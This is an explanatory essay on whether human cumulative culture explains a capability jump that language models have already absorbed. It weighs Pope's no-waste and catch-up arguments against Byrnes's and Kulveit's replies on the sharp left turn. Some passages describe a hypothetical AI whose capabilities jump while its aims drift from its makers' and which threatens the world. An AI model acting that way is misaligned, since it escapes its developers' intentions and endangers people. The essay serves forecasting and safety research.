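# Whether language models have already used up the capability jump that human culture made possible

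## Evolution, culture and the expected jump in AI capabilities

Some AI safety researchers expect AI capabilities to jump suddenly, and one of their main reasons is that human capabilities seem to have done so. *Homo sapiens* is a young species. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) dates its origin to a few hundred thousand years ago, and the first placental mammals to about 100 million years ago. In those few hundred thousand years, humans settled deserts and tundra, took up farming and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees, their closest living relatives, did nothing comparable.

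Anthropologists and biologists still argue about what caused the jump in human capabilities. A leading account credits culture: people began to pass on what they had learned, so each generation could start from what the last one knew. Developers train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on enormous quantities of human writing. If the cultural account is right, the models may have absorbed all at once what humans took thousands of generations to collect, in which case they will not get a second jump of that kind. Other researchers think this is the wrong lesson to draw from human history.

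### Two speeds of learning

Some of what an animal does is innate. Individuals whose genes suit their surroundings leave more offspring, so those genes become more common, and over many generations the species acquires behaviour that its members don't have to learn. Spiders hunt from birth and a colt walks within hours. Zador also describes how researchers could separate innate from learned behaviour in deer mice. Related species dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows shaped like those of their biological parents.

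The rest is within-lifetime learning, meaning what one brain learns between birth and death rather than what natural selection changes in the genes. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Inheritance and learning work together. Humans and other primates have a patch of brain tissue that specialises in faces, and they learn from experience whose face is whose.

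Having to learn puts young animals at a disadvantage. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and a rival that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end at the same level, the first outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage only when it leads to a higher final level, for example because the environment changes too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, and that humans, with their long childhood, are an outlier.

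Natural selection gets roughly one round per generation, while a brain adjusts itself continuously. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope estimates that a brain making two adjustments per second makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. The comparison is crude, because there is no agreed way to count a brain's learning steps and one adjustment in a brain is not the same unit as one round of selection. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, a brain would still make more than a million adjustments for each round of selection.

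Genes can also carry only a limited amount of information. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) ask how a comparatively simple genome can produce neural circuits with trillions of connections. Zador argues that the genome cannot list every connection and instead carries compressed rules for wiring a brain. What an individual learns changes its brain but not those rules. An old animal that knows every waterhole in its range cannot pass that knowledge on through its genes, so the knowledge is lost when the animal dies unless its young have learned it by watching or following.

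### How culture joins one lifetime to the next

Many species learn from one another. Meerkat pups, for example, learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters had introduced. The habit spread but did not change, whereas human traditions often keep improving. Researchers use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge and skills that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone.

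*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) reduces the idea to a repeating cycle. Somebody changes a behaviour or a tool, usually through their own trial and error. Others copy the change, and the new version performs better than the old one by some measure, such as the sharpness of a blade or the length of a route. The cycle then repeats, adding further improvements. An innovation that nobody copies disappears with its inventor, and if the cycle doesn't repeat, a behaviour can spread without improving further, as with the meerkats and their eggs. Fashions in first names also pass from person to person and keep changing, but they don't qualify because newer names work no better than older ones. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forward and cannot slip back.

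The clause about what one person could invent comes from the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whom Mesoudi and Thornton quote at length. Their example is the !Kung San of the Kalahari, who need to know which plants are edible in which season and how to find water, track game and make arrow poison. The Inuit, who live on Arctic ice, have the same kind of brain but entirely different knowledge. No other animal occupies such a range of habitats, and genes cannot explain the difference between the two ways of life.

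Culture can even preserve knowledge that an individual's own judgement would reject. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* takes an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and cooks make it edible by long leaching and toasting. A cook who shortened the procedure and judged the result by taste would notice nothing wrong, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. The article's more general point is that people of fairly modest individual intelligence, inventing and selecting over many generations, can develop techniques far more sophisticated than any lone genius could.

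All this produces the cultural stock, which is all the knowledge and skill humanity has accumulated, whether or not it is written down. Once this stock exists, the fast process no longer starts from zero with each birth, because a child uses some of its billion or so learning steps on material that earlier people have sorted through.

This account has serious critics. Mesoudi and Thornton report that some evolutionary psychologists attribute complex human behaviour to genetic evolution and the individual intelligence it produced, and give culture no meaningful role. Other researchers have claimed to find cumulative culture in chimpanzees, crows and pigeons. If they are right, cumulative culture, at least in its simplest form, would be a poor explanation of why only humans made such a large jump in capabilities.

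### How a language model learns

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. "Learning" here means only that the network extracts statistical regularities from data and stores them in its weights, as Zador describes it.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-written text. It goes as follows:

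1. The developers start with random weights and a huge collection of books, web pages, articles and computer code.
2. The training program feeds the model a passage, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be a fragment of a word).
3. The program compares the prediction with the word the author actually wrote. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right word. With natural logarithms, a model that gave it 90% has an error of about 0.1, and a model that gave it 1% has an error of about 4.6.
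4. A procedure called gradient descent works out which way to move each weight so that the error shrinks, and moves all of them slightly.
5. The program repeats this across the collection, for trillions of words in the largest runs. Then the developers stop and keep the weights as they stand.

The result is a fixed model. Nobody typed any facts into it, but it can finish a sentence from a chemistry textbook because weights that capture some chemistry predict chemistry textbooks better.

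Developers usually then train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts at tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. In use, a model also has a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. What it learns from this text does not change its weights and is lost afterwards unless someone saves the text and supplies it again.

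### Overhang

An overhang is a resource that has built up unused and can produce a sudden gain once something is able to use it. Egyptian hieroglyphic inscriptions are an example. Scribes produced them for more than three thousand years, and then nobody could read them for about fourteen centuries. After Jean-François Champollion's brilliant decipherment of the script in the 1820s, scholars gained access to the whole backlog within a few decades. The gain was so large because so many inscriptions had accumulated.

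The idea applies twice in human history. Before culture, each generation learned a vast amount and then lost nearly all of it, so any species that found a way to keep more could gain a lot. Much later, accumulated culture became a similar untapped resource for machines. The forum post *Is there a culture overhang* raises the possibility that an AI trained on culture would quickly reach the level of that culture but have more trouble going beyond it.

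### The sharp left turn

The best-known forecast of a jump comes from two members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. One of them, Nate Soares, named it the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes, meaning that it performs well far outside the situations it trained on. It would generalize so well that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology and more or less singlehandedly threatens the world. He thinks it will probably not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon with brains that evolved among foragers, without many generations of selection for rocket engineering.

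Soares cites human history as the one real example of intelligence developing. He suggests that a graph of the airspeed, altitude or cargo capacity that animals have achieved over time would bend sharply when humans and their machines arrive. His forecast does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself. He thinks that process could produce the jump in capabilities, but notes that humans have far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

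Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same comparison in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, also from 2022, where hominids "once they finally started to generalize" extended their abilities as far as Moon landings. He argues that we should expect the same of other minds because a fairly simple core structure explains why general reasoning works at all. Wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions, and the errors supply a correction, whether through natural selection or gradient descent. He concludes that any such process, pushed far enough, should find the same core, and that a system with this core can apply it to problems it never met in training.

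The forecast covers both capability and alignment, which is the degree to which an AI pursues what its developers intended. It predicts that AI ability will jump quickly across many fields, and Soares and Yudkowsky both expect alignment to fail at the same moment. Natural selection favoured humans who left many copies of their genes, yet humans invented contraception once they understood enough biology. Soares explains the difference by saying that many kinds of training pull a system towards accurate thinking, while nothing pulls it with similar force towards its makers' goals. Either change could happen without the other. An AI could abruptly become more capable and keep its aims, or its aims could drift during years of gradual progress. The dispute over culture concerns the capability jump, while alignment is a separate subject with a large literature.

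Yudkowsky's chronology of human capabilities can be read in more than one way. He places the start of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human "takeoff", with most advanced technology in a burst near the end, and he mentions that people in this period "started being programmed a lot more by cultural evolution". But Steven Byrnes, whose later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, shares many of Soares's worries, holds that humans 100,000 years ago had basically similar anatomy and intelligence to people today. If so, changes in the individual brain don't explain the timing of the burst. Accumulated knowledge explains it better, though only a brain that could acquire and extend such knowledge would have benefited.

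Among the replies he usually hears, Soares lists the objection that humans won simply because they invented culture, and that nothing which starts out inside an existing culture can repeat the feat, but he declines to argue the point there. Yudkowsky anticipates a related reply, that gradient descent has a wider channel for information than natural selection does. He answers that human evolution is the only observed case of such a process producing general intelligence, so anyone who sets it aside deserves suspicion. A single case shows that a jump can happen, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause, because larger brains, language and culture arose together in one lineage, and AI training may reproduce some of these and not others.

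Pope later developed the objection into a full argument that AI training lacks the waste that made the human jump possible. Byrnes answered that passing ideas on is only part of how knowledge grows. Their disagreement matters because the two explanations of the human jump lead to different forecasts for AI. If a better brain was the main cause, a better learning algorithm could set off another jump, however much text the model had already been trained on. But if culture was the main cause, a pretrained model has already received a large part of what made the difference, and it is unclear whether AI has a similar jump still to come.

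## The case that the jump happened once and is already in the models

Two arguments lead to the conclusion that AI has no comparable jump still to come. The no-waste argument is that AI training involves no loss like the one that death imposed on animals, so AI cannot gain what humans gained by reducing that loss. The catch-up argument is that language models improve fast because they copy a culture that already exists, and they will slow down when little is left to copy. The arguments depend on different facts, so someone could accept either one and reject the other.

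### The no-waste argument

Pope published the first argument in April 2023, in an essay that later won a prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It has six steps:

1. Brains learn far faster than natural selection changes genes.
2. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it, so this fast learning added very little to the abilities of later generations.
3. Human capabilities jumped when people began to pass on enough of their learning for it to build up.
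4. The jump was so large because the earlier loss had been so large, and not because learning systems in general tend to improve in leaps.
5. AI developers don't train models in a way that throws away nearly all the learning, so they have no loss of that size to fix.
6. Human history therefore gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

Critics have challenged step 2 of Pope's argument because other animals do pass on some learning, as the meerkats show. Pope likens the human handover in step 3 to knowledge distillation, a technique in which developers train one network on the outputs of another. The children learn from better material than their parents did, even though their brains are no better.

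On this account, capabilities could jump without a sudden change in the brain. Pope thinks the abilities of ancestral humans rose smoothly as their brains became larger or more efficient, but that this made little difference until culture could accumulate the results. He expects more computing power or better algorithms to improve AI models gradually too.

Pope defends the step from humans to AI with a deliberately silly story. A carmaker hears that a rival's cars sometimes explode and fears that its own will too. It then learns that insane space clowns run the rival company and fit landmines where the hubcaps should go. Since the first carmaker uses ordinary hubcaps, it can learn nothing about its own cars from those explosions. Pope likewise argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks it, then we should not use evolution to forecast AI, even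 as an illustration.

The logic is sound, but the first condition is harder to meet than it looks in the story. Anyone can inspect a wheel and find a landmine, but the cause of the human jump is still in dispute. The argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence for step 3.

### The size of the loss

Pope extends his count of a brain's learning steps into a rough estimate of how much faster culture is than genetic evolution:

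1. At two adjustments per second, a brain makes about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation (he writes 1.2 billion).
2. One ten-thousandth of what a generation learns enters the lasting store of culture. This is equivalent to about 126,000 adjustments.
3. Natural selection makes one adjustment per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

Most of these inputs are guesses. Pope calls two adjustments per second conservative and introduces the one in 10,000 as an assumption, but he has no measurement behind either. A brain's adjustments and rounds of selection are also not equivalent, so comparing them could bias the result either way. He suspects that the comparison understates the advantage of culture, because the brain is probably the better learner. But a single round of selection can change how common many genes are across a population, so counting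 it as one step may understate what evolution does.

Even if the guesses together are too generous by a factor of 10,000, culture would still advance about 13 times faster than genes. A more serious weakness is that Pope treats accumulated culture as permanent. In reality, people forget techniques, and experts die without teaching anyone. How much knowledge a population keeps from one generation to the next may matter more than how fast its members learn.

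### A simple model of retention

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose each generation learns an amount *L* by its own efforts, on top of what it inherits, and a fraction *f* of everything it knows reaches the next generation. If one generation inherits a stock *K*, the next inherits

*f* × (*K* + *L*).

If *f* = 0.9 and the first generation inherits nothing, the second inherits 0.9*L*, the third 1.71*L* and the fourth 2.44*L*. The stock grows, but so does the loss at each handover, which is always a tenth of the total. Eventually each generation loses as much as it discovers, and the stock settles at *fL*/(1 − *f*). That is 9*L* for *f* = 0.9, but only *L* for *f* = 0.5. If *f* were one in 10,000, there would be almost no culture. Pope's estimate works with such a small fraction only because he applies the loss once, when knowledge enters the store, and not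 again at every generation.

In this version growth always stops. It need not stop if knowledge helps people to find more knowledge, as the control of fire led to pottery and metalworking. Suppose each unit of inherited knowledge produces *g* further units in a generation. The next generation then inherits

*f* × ((1 + *g*)*K* + *L*).

If *f*(1 + *g*) is below 1, the stock still levels off at *fL*/(1 − *f*(1 + *g*)). If *f*(1 + *g*) is above 1, every generation passes on more than it received, and the stock never stops growing. With *g* = 0.05, the threshold is *f* ≈ 0.952. The table shows two populations that start from nothing, one with *f* below that threshold and one with *f* above it.

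| Handovers so far | Stock if *f* = 0.94 | Stock if *f* = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9*L* | 10.5*L* |
| 100 | 53*L* | 275*L* |
| 200 | 67*L* | 2,000*L* |
| 400 | 72*L* | 80,000*L* |

The members of both populations learn equally well on their own, and the only difference is that one population keeps three percentage points more of what it knows. After ten handovers an observer could hardly tell them apart. After 400 handovers, or 8,000 years if a generation lasts 20, the population that keeps less has stopped at about 72*L* and the other has more than a thousand times as much. This supports Pope's claim that a huge difference in capabilities doesn't require a huge difference in brains. It also shows that crossing the line need not look sudden to the people who live through it, since the growing population's stock eventually doubles only once every 38 generations, or about 760 years.

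The model also shows a gap in the no-waste argument. A population can cross the line by keeping more of what it knows, which raises *f*, or by getting more new ideas out of it, which raises *g*. With *f* fixed at 0.94, growth becomes endless once *g* passes about 0.064. Better teaching, language or writing would mainly raise *f*, while greater inventiveness or better judgement about which ideas to pursue would mainly raise *g*. Pope's explanation of the human jump is about *f*. If the decisive change was in *g*, a small improvement in the brain could have caused the jump after all, and an AI system might still have a similar line to cross even if its training wastes nothing.

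### Why AI training is different

Step 5 depends on a difference between evolution and ordinary AI training. Evolution has a slow outer process, natural selection, and a fast inner one, learning within each brain. To copy this, a developer would start a model from random weights, let it take billions of learning steps, make one small change to the design, delete the model and begin again. Pope agrees that such a system's capabilities would jump as soon as each model could pass something useful to its successor.

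Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, because spreading it over millions of tiny ones would waste nearly all of it. They learned this from research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computation used. During the large model's training, each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the last step left, so learning accumulates from the beginning. Pope says that in this sense developers have "already figured out and applied the sharp left turn" to AI.

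Pope cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the company's main model when he wrote. OpenAI predicted some aspects of its performance from smaller models that used between 1,000 and 10,000 times less computation, so it could do much of its tuning on them before training the large model. Pope doubts that tuning GPT-4 took as much computation in total as the final run, let alone many times more. This is an informed guess, since he doesn't have OpenAI's accounts. But the guess would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for GPT-4 to resemble evolution, in which he estimates the inner process gets billions of times more optimization than the outer one.

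The predictions also lend some support to his view that models improve smoothly with scale. But they covered only "some aspects" of performance, and a model's average error can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears rather suddenly.

Pope mentions Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for building AI that learns on two levels. An outer process looks for starting weights from which an inner process can learn new tasks quickly. The inner process used between 10 and 40 times more computation than the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all the inner computation, and in some versions all of it, and got about the same performance. Pope concludes that a gap of even a few factors of ten is inefficient, so developers have no reason to create a gap of a factor of billions. This is decent evidence about the methods of 2023, but a few experiments cannot rule out a future design in which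 the inner process does far more of the learning.

Pope argues that to reproduce the human jump by the same mechanism, an AI project would have to create an inner learner whose training signal contains nothing about human goals, give that learner billions of times more optimization power than the process that built it, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this a foolish design even for someone who cares only about capabilities.

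One objection is that AI companies usually train each new model from scratch, which throws away what the previous model learned. Pope accepts this but thinks it matters little. Each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before, so even perfect reuse of the earlier computation would speed up progress far less than culture did for humans. His essay doesn't settle how much AI development discards in total, including whatever models work out during use and don't retain.

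### The catch-up argument

The catch-up argument also begins with culture, but it gives a different reason for expecting no second jump:

1. Most of what a modern person can do comes from culture and not from that person's own inventions.
2. Over many generations, people have put culture into forms that are easy to learn, pass on and combine.
3. Pretraining gives a model a large part of this material in a short time, so the model rises quickly towards the level of the people who produced it.
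4. Beyond that level there is nothing ready-made to copy. New knowledge has to come from experiment and trial and error, which are much slower than reading.
5. AI progress will therefore be fast up to the edge of human culture and slower beyond it.

The second premise, from the forum post about a culture overhang, explains why copying should be so much faster than discovery. It took some of the best mathematicians in Europe to invent calculus, for example, and their successors needed well over a century to put it on firm logical foundations. Students now learn the basics in a year because generations of teachers have improved the notation, chosen the clearest examples and dropped the dead ends. If AI systems learn in roughly the way people do, this editing helps them too. A model that is good at learning calculus from textbooks may therefore be much less good at inventing something comparable,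 because no textbook for it exists yet.

Aleksi Liimatainen makes a similar forecast in a short forum comment. He suspects that learning from the cultural record goes quickly until it reaches a point somewhat above human level, then flattens to some extent. To go further, an AI might need computing power and chances to learn on the scale of humanity as a whole rather than one person. He bases this suspicion partly on a contested theory that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, is a general-purpose learning machine.

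The words "somewhat above human level" make the forecast harder to test. No person has read more than a small fraction of what humans have written, so a model that absorbed most of it could outperform every individual in breadth. It might also find connections between fields whose specialists never read each other's work. The forum post allows for this, since it predicts that models will make the easy discoveries just past the frontier before they slow down. A few new results from AI would therefore not refute the catch-up argument, though a long run of important ones with no sign of slowing would.

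A reply to the same post distinguishes the amount of data from the level of the culture that produced it. It describes a hypothetical world in the year 1500 whose people had recorded and labelled everything they did for thousands of years. An AI trained on those records would have an immense amount of data, but from a culture no more advanced than that of 1500. By the logic of the catch-up argument, it would soon become an excellent physician by the standards of 1500 and then find it hard to discover germs. Its limit would be the best knowledge in the records, and more records of the same kind would help only a little.

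The main step in this reasoning predates Pope's essay. It appears in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, from when GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, was still the example of a current system. The discussion distinguishes the ability to invent things from scratch from the ability to absorb culture. If humans dominate other animals because they can absorb culture, a sudden jump in AI becomes less likely, because language models can already do this to some extent. The sharp step would have been from not absorbing culture at all to absorbing it badly, and AI has already taken that step.

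Participants in that discussion found two problems. People invent using concepts and tools from culture, so the two abilities are hard to measure separately. Inventions can also make further invention easier, so a slow improvement in inventiveness could still lead to a fast rise in capabilities once the feedback became strong enough. The second problem corresponds to *g* in the retention model and also applies to the no-waste argument.

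### Where the two arguments part

According to the catch-up argument, models are improving more slowly because they have already taken in most of the human culture available to copy. The no-waste argument doesn't depend on how much is left to copy, because it concerns how training retains what a model has learned. It would apply equally to a model that had read a thousandth of the world's books or to one that had learned only from its own experiments.

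Suppose archaeologists dug up the library of a lost civilization with science far ahead of ours. The catch-up argument implies that models trained on it would have another burst of rapid progress. Under the no-waste argument, that burst could still happen, but it wouldn't be a repeat of the human jump, because the models would only have received more and better data.

The two arguments also fail under different conditions. If AI systems pass the frontier of human knowledge and keep improving at the same speed, the catch-up argument is wrong. That result would not count against the no-waste argument, which contains no prediction of a slowdown. Two other findings would seriously weaken the no-waste argument: a leap in capabilities across many fields at once without a matching increase in computing power or data, or the discovery of a large store of learning that AI development currently throws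 away.

### What Pope concedes

Pope says a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, is still possible, and he names two ways it could happen. AI systems could contribute to AI research and help build better systems, with progress accelerating sharply around the time their contributions overtake those of human researchers. AI systems could also seek out new training data for themselves. He gives the example of an AI that tries to improve at bioengineering by repeatedly collecting and analysing biological data, much faster than human scientists do.

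Both processes resemble culture, since the output of one round becomes the training material of the next. Pope still expects either one to produce a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans. Human capabilities suddenly began to build on culture, which works many thousands of times faster than genetic evolution. AI research and data collection already run at the speed of human culture, so he sees no similar speedup still to come.

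He also expects the gains to be narrower. Human abilities became broad because people extended their "training data" into one field after another, above all through science, and he sees no reason for an AI to suddenly get better at everything unless its data expands in the same way. An AI that collected biological data would mostly improve at biology. This argument fits the second route better than the first, because AI research is meant to produce better learning algorithms, and a better algorithm could help in every field at once.

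Pope's concession about AI research is a large one. He points out that humans never had this kind of feedback, and concludes that evidence from AI development is a better guide to it than evolution is. But if the process has no counterpart in human history, we cannot use that history to show that its effects will be small. A smaller jump than the human one could also be very large. Pope estimates that culture was about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, and a speed-up one-thousandth as large would still compress a century of progress into a year.

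## Why defenders of the sharp left turn are not persuaded

Pope's critics dispute both his account of the human jump and his claim that AI training has no comparable waste. Some share his doubts about comparing AI training with natural selection but expect a jump for other reasons. One thinks nobody understands the human case well enough to draw Pope's conclusion from it.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

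Byrnes objects that Pope explains only part of how knowledge grows. Natural selection needs variation, a way of keeping the variants that work, and further variation on top of those. Byrnes argues that science has the same structure. People produce ideas and pass them on (generation), keep the good ones (selection) and build new ideas on the ones they kept (accumulation). Pope's comparison of humans with other animals concerns how much they can pass on, which belongs to generation. Language models resemble humans in this respect, and Byrnes agrees that this matters. A model capable only of generation can keep up with human knowledge and even add to it a little, as long as people pick out its good ideas. Without those people, he expects nonsense to pile up.

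He imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, also improved the longer it trained by playing against itself. But AlphaZero had a checker, a reliable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, because the rules of chess determined who had won. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, can do the same job. The mathematicians in the building don't have a checker, and earlier mathematicians built the whole subject without one.

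They have discernment instead, which is Byrnes's word for the ability to judge, without an outside checker, whether an idea is plausible and coherent. Discernment is different from quickness. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck described himself as a clumsy ox beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily, yet he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics. Discernment matters most outside mathematics and games, because no program can check a military strategy, a business plan or a piece of moral philosophy.

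If this account is right, human capabilities may have jumped because humans combined all three ingredients, and AI could still have the same jump ahead of it. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that publicly available models did not combine them to any significant degree. When scientists discover that an idea is wrong, the next textbook leaves it out and the next generation learns from a better book. He saw nothing comparable in a model that notices a mistake during a conversation but keeps the same weights afterwards. He also warned that unreleased models might already be different.

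### Improving without an outside checker

Pope's answer is that a model can improve on its own in any field where it judges its outputs better than it produces them. He explained how in a long reply to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, under Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*:

1. Train a model on some data, so that its outputs cover roughly the range of quality found in the data.
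2. Find a classifier that can tell the better outputs from the worse ones. It can be another model, a person, or a program that runs the output and scores the result.
3. Keep drawing outputs from the model and save the ones that score well.
4. Train a new model on the saved outputs and repeat.

It matters which mistakes the classifier makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a model's answers are right, 80% are obviously wrong, and 10% are wrong but convincing. The classifier passes 90% of the right answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones, and 90% of the convincing mistakes. If each new model reproduces the mixture that the classifier passed, the share of right answers rises to about 35% after one round and 48% after two. It then levels off at 50%, because the only mistakes left are the convincing ones, which the classifier passes as often as right answers.

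A slight bias would be worse. If the classifier passed 95% of the convincing mistakes, only about 6% of the answers would be right after 50 rounds, fewer than at the start. Mowshowitz raised this danger in his reply to Pope. He expects a model trained this way to inherit and amplify the classifier's flaws.

Pope accepts that the procedure usually stalls because, in most fields, the classifier's scores eventually stop tracking real quality. He calls chess an extreme exception. He remarks that the world would look very different if some easy test could reliably pick the better of two scientific theories or engineering designs.

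Byrnes replies that Pope underrates human discernment, which improves with use. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are sound and which are important. In the invented example, the classifier would learn to spot convincing mistakes, and the share of right answers would start rising again.

Pope had allowed for this. He wrote that developers could build a new classifier from the improved model, and that a model's judgement might improve along with its outputs. So he and Byrnes disagree about how far a judge can improve when nothing outside corrects it. Mathematics is a favourable case for Byrnes, since a proof consists of small steps that colleagues can check. He imagines a cynic who says that the fields without outside checks, such as moral philosophy and economics, are the ones that have made little progress in fifty years. Byrnes thinks this is partly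 true but much too strong. The objection still limits what we can conclude from the mathematicians, because success in a field with unusually clear standards doesn't show how well discernment works where experts can't agree on what counts as success.

Byrnes is more persuasive about experimental science. Pope suggested that an AI could take off by collecting new data very quickly, which would make data the limiting factor. But some scientists make far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement, because they choose better experiments and understand the results better. Byrnes adds that hundreds of thousands of published papers contain poorly analysed data. An AI with better judgement could learn from those papers without running new experiments, so it could improve before collecting the new data that Pope expects it to need in each field.

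### The story of Ev

Like Pope, Byrnes thinks that natural selection is too different from AI training to teach us much about it, so he replaces it with a story about an intelligent designer called Ev. She designs humans 100,000 years ago and gives them brains that learn during a lifetime, along with innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in Africa and then leaves. The story assumes that the brain does not evolve any further. When Ev returns in 2025, she finds nuclear weapons, video games and hormonal contraception.

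In the story, Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, and learning within a human lifetime stands for the AI's training. While Ev was away, nobody gave humans bigger brains or new training data. Language models, by contrast, have improved mostly because engineers supplied more computing power, more data and better methods. Byrnes's sharp left turn is the change from that kind of progress to progress that the AI sustains by itself. He distinguishes this from automated AI research, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The equivalent in the story would be humans breeding cleverer descendants, which they didn't do.

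Byrnes imagines a designer, Ev, who made wasps and trees as well as humans and checks on each creation after 5,000 generations. Humans surprised her most. Byrnes uses this example to argue against the idea that the human jump came from a one-off repair. If it had come from a single switch, from no science to some science, most of the surprise would be over by now. He is confident that another 100,000 years would shock Ev even more, because people are still producing, selecting and building on ideas.

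The story shows that capabilities can grow enormously while brains stay the same. But Pope believes that too, and credits culture for the growth. The story also isn't much use for predicting speed. Humans spent most of those 100,000 years as foragers, so the growth looks sudden only when compared with the pace of genetic evolution.

Byrnes cites AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in days, as evidence that the jump could be fast. In a comment under Pope's essay, he proposed that language models could take off quickly once this kind of self-driven learning worked reliably on them, and that the advance would not be confined to one field. Another commenter doubted that there would be a leap and expected self-driven learning to improve step by step, like other techniques. He argued that developers could already make a model teach itself some mathematics, but had little reason to try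 until text ran short, because improving it by predicting human text took less computation. He roughly guessed that self-driven learning would need less than 100 times as much computation as ordinary training for the same gain, and possibly only about five times as much.

Byrnes answered by comparing two ways to spend a week looking for a good AI experiment. You can read randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one second per word, or you can follow whatever seems promising and reread what confuses you. The second is obviously better. The commenter agreed that this is true of people. He also said that an AI that learned as efficiently as humans, with a model's memory and a lifespan of hundreds of thousands of years, would certainly take off extremely fast, but he didn't expect anyone to build one in a single step.

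By 2025 Byrnes himself thought the change would probably be more gradual than a single training run, taking perhaps a couple of years. The two therefore disagree less than it first appears. Byrnes's reply is still a reason to think that AI could have a large gain to come, but it is a weaker reason to expect that gain to be sudden.

Pope doesn't rule out a sudden gain from a new algorithm. When Byrnes suggested that such an algorithm might let one training run produce a qualitatively better model, Pope replied that his essay was about the mechanism behind the human jump and that jumps from other sources were more likely. That is a reasonable defence of the essay, but it means the no-waste argument covers only one of the routes to a sudden jump.

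### Animals that already passed on learning

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the historical half of the argument, objecting that animals have many ways of passing things on without genes. Young animals imitate their parents and inherit microbes and hormonal signals from their mothers, and beavers take over dams that earlier beavers built. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of the cortex. Kulveit thinks they serve to copy behaviour in bulk, although neuroscientists disagree about their function.

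If passing on more learning brought such huge gains, the ability to do so should have evolved many times. In a comment under Pope's essay, Kulveit argued that, if so, every species that learns a lot from its parents should have built a civilization.

Pope answers by distinguishing the level of knowledge from its growth. He thinks the animal channels already carry about as much as they can. Suppose parental teaching puts young meerkats as far ahead as 100 generations of genetic evolution would. If the channel can carry no more, meerkats will always be 100 generations ahead of where their genes alone would put them. Human culture can carry more and more, so each generation's learning speeds up progress as well as raising the starting point.

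This is a good answer to the claim that meerkats and beavers are counterexamples to Pope's argument. It is also consistent with the retention model, in which a population can keep much of what it learns and its knowledge can still level off.

Kulveit doesn't accept that the channels were full. He thinks imitation could probably carry as much as a young brain can learn, and that animals pass on so little because passing on more would not be worth the effort. He compares this to an old telephone line, which can carry much more than a voice call uses. With a modem at each end, the same wire carries far more information. Symbolic language could have worked like the modems. Researchers have taught signs to captive apes, though they disagree about how much language the apes learned. If even a simple sign language would have helped wild apes, they may have had the brains for it and lacked only the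 invention.

Kulveit takes the idea to its limit in a thought experiment set in a fantasy world. A human ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits, the first piece of culture that copies itself, can cast a spell and becomes 50% fitter. A 128-bit message is about as long as 16 typed letters, so almost any channel could carry it, but there are roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible messages of that length. A species could have plenty of capacity to pass on such messages for millions of years and gain nothing from it, until somebody found the right one by chance and everything changed within a few generations.

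The password thought experiment shows that a jump can come from making a missing discovery as well as from widening a narrow channel, even though no one thinks human culture began with a password. The difference matters for AI because Pope can say that training has already widened the channel, but not that it has already made whatever discovery is missing.

Kulveit suspects that culture was a new kind of search, not just more data for the same brains. Ideas spread, change and compete as genes do, but much faster and across many brains at once. An idea multiplies if each holder passes it to more than one other person on average, while a slightly less catchy idea dies out. A small change in brains or social life could therefore have made ideas start multiplying rapidly. He also lists rival explanations, such as an arms race in outwitting other people, life in larger groups, and selection for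 tamer humans, and doesn't claim to know which is right.

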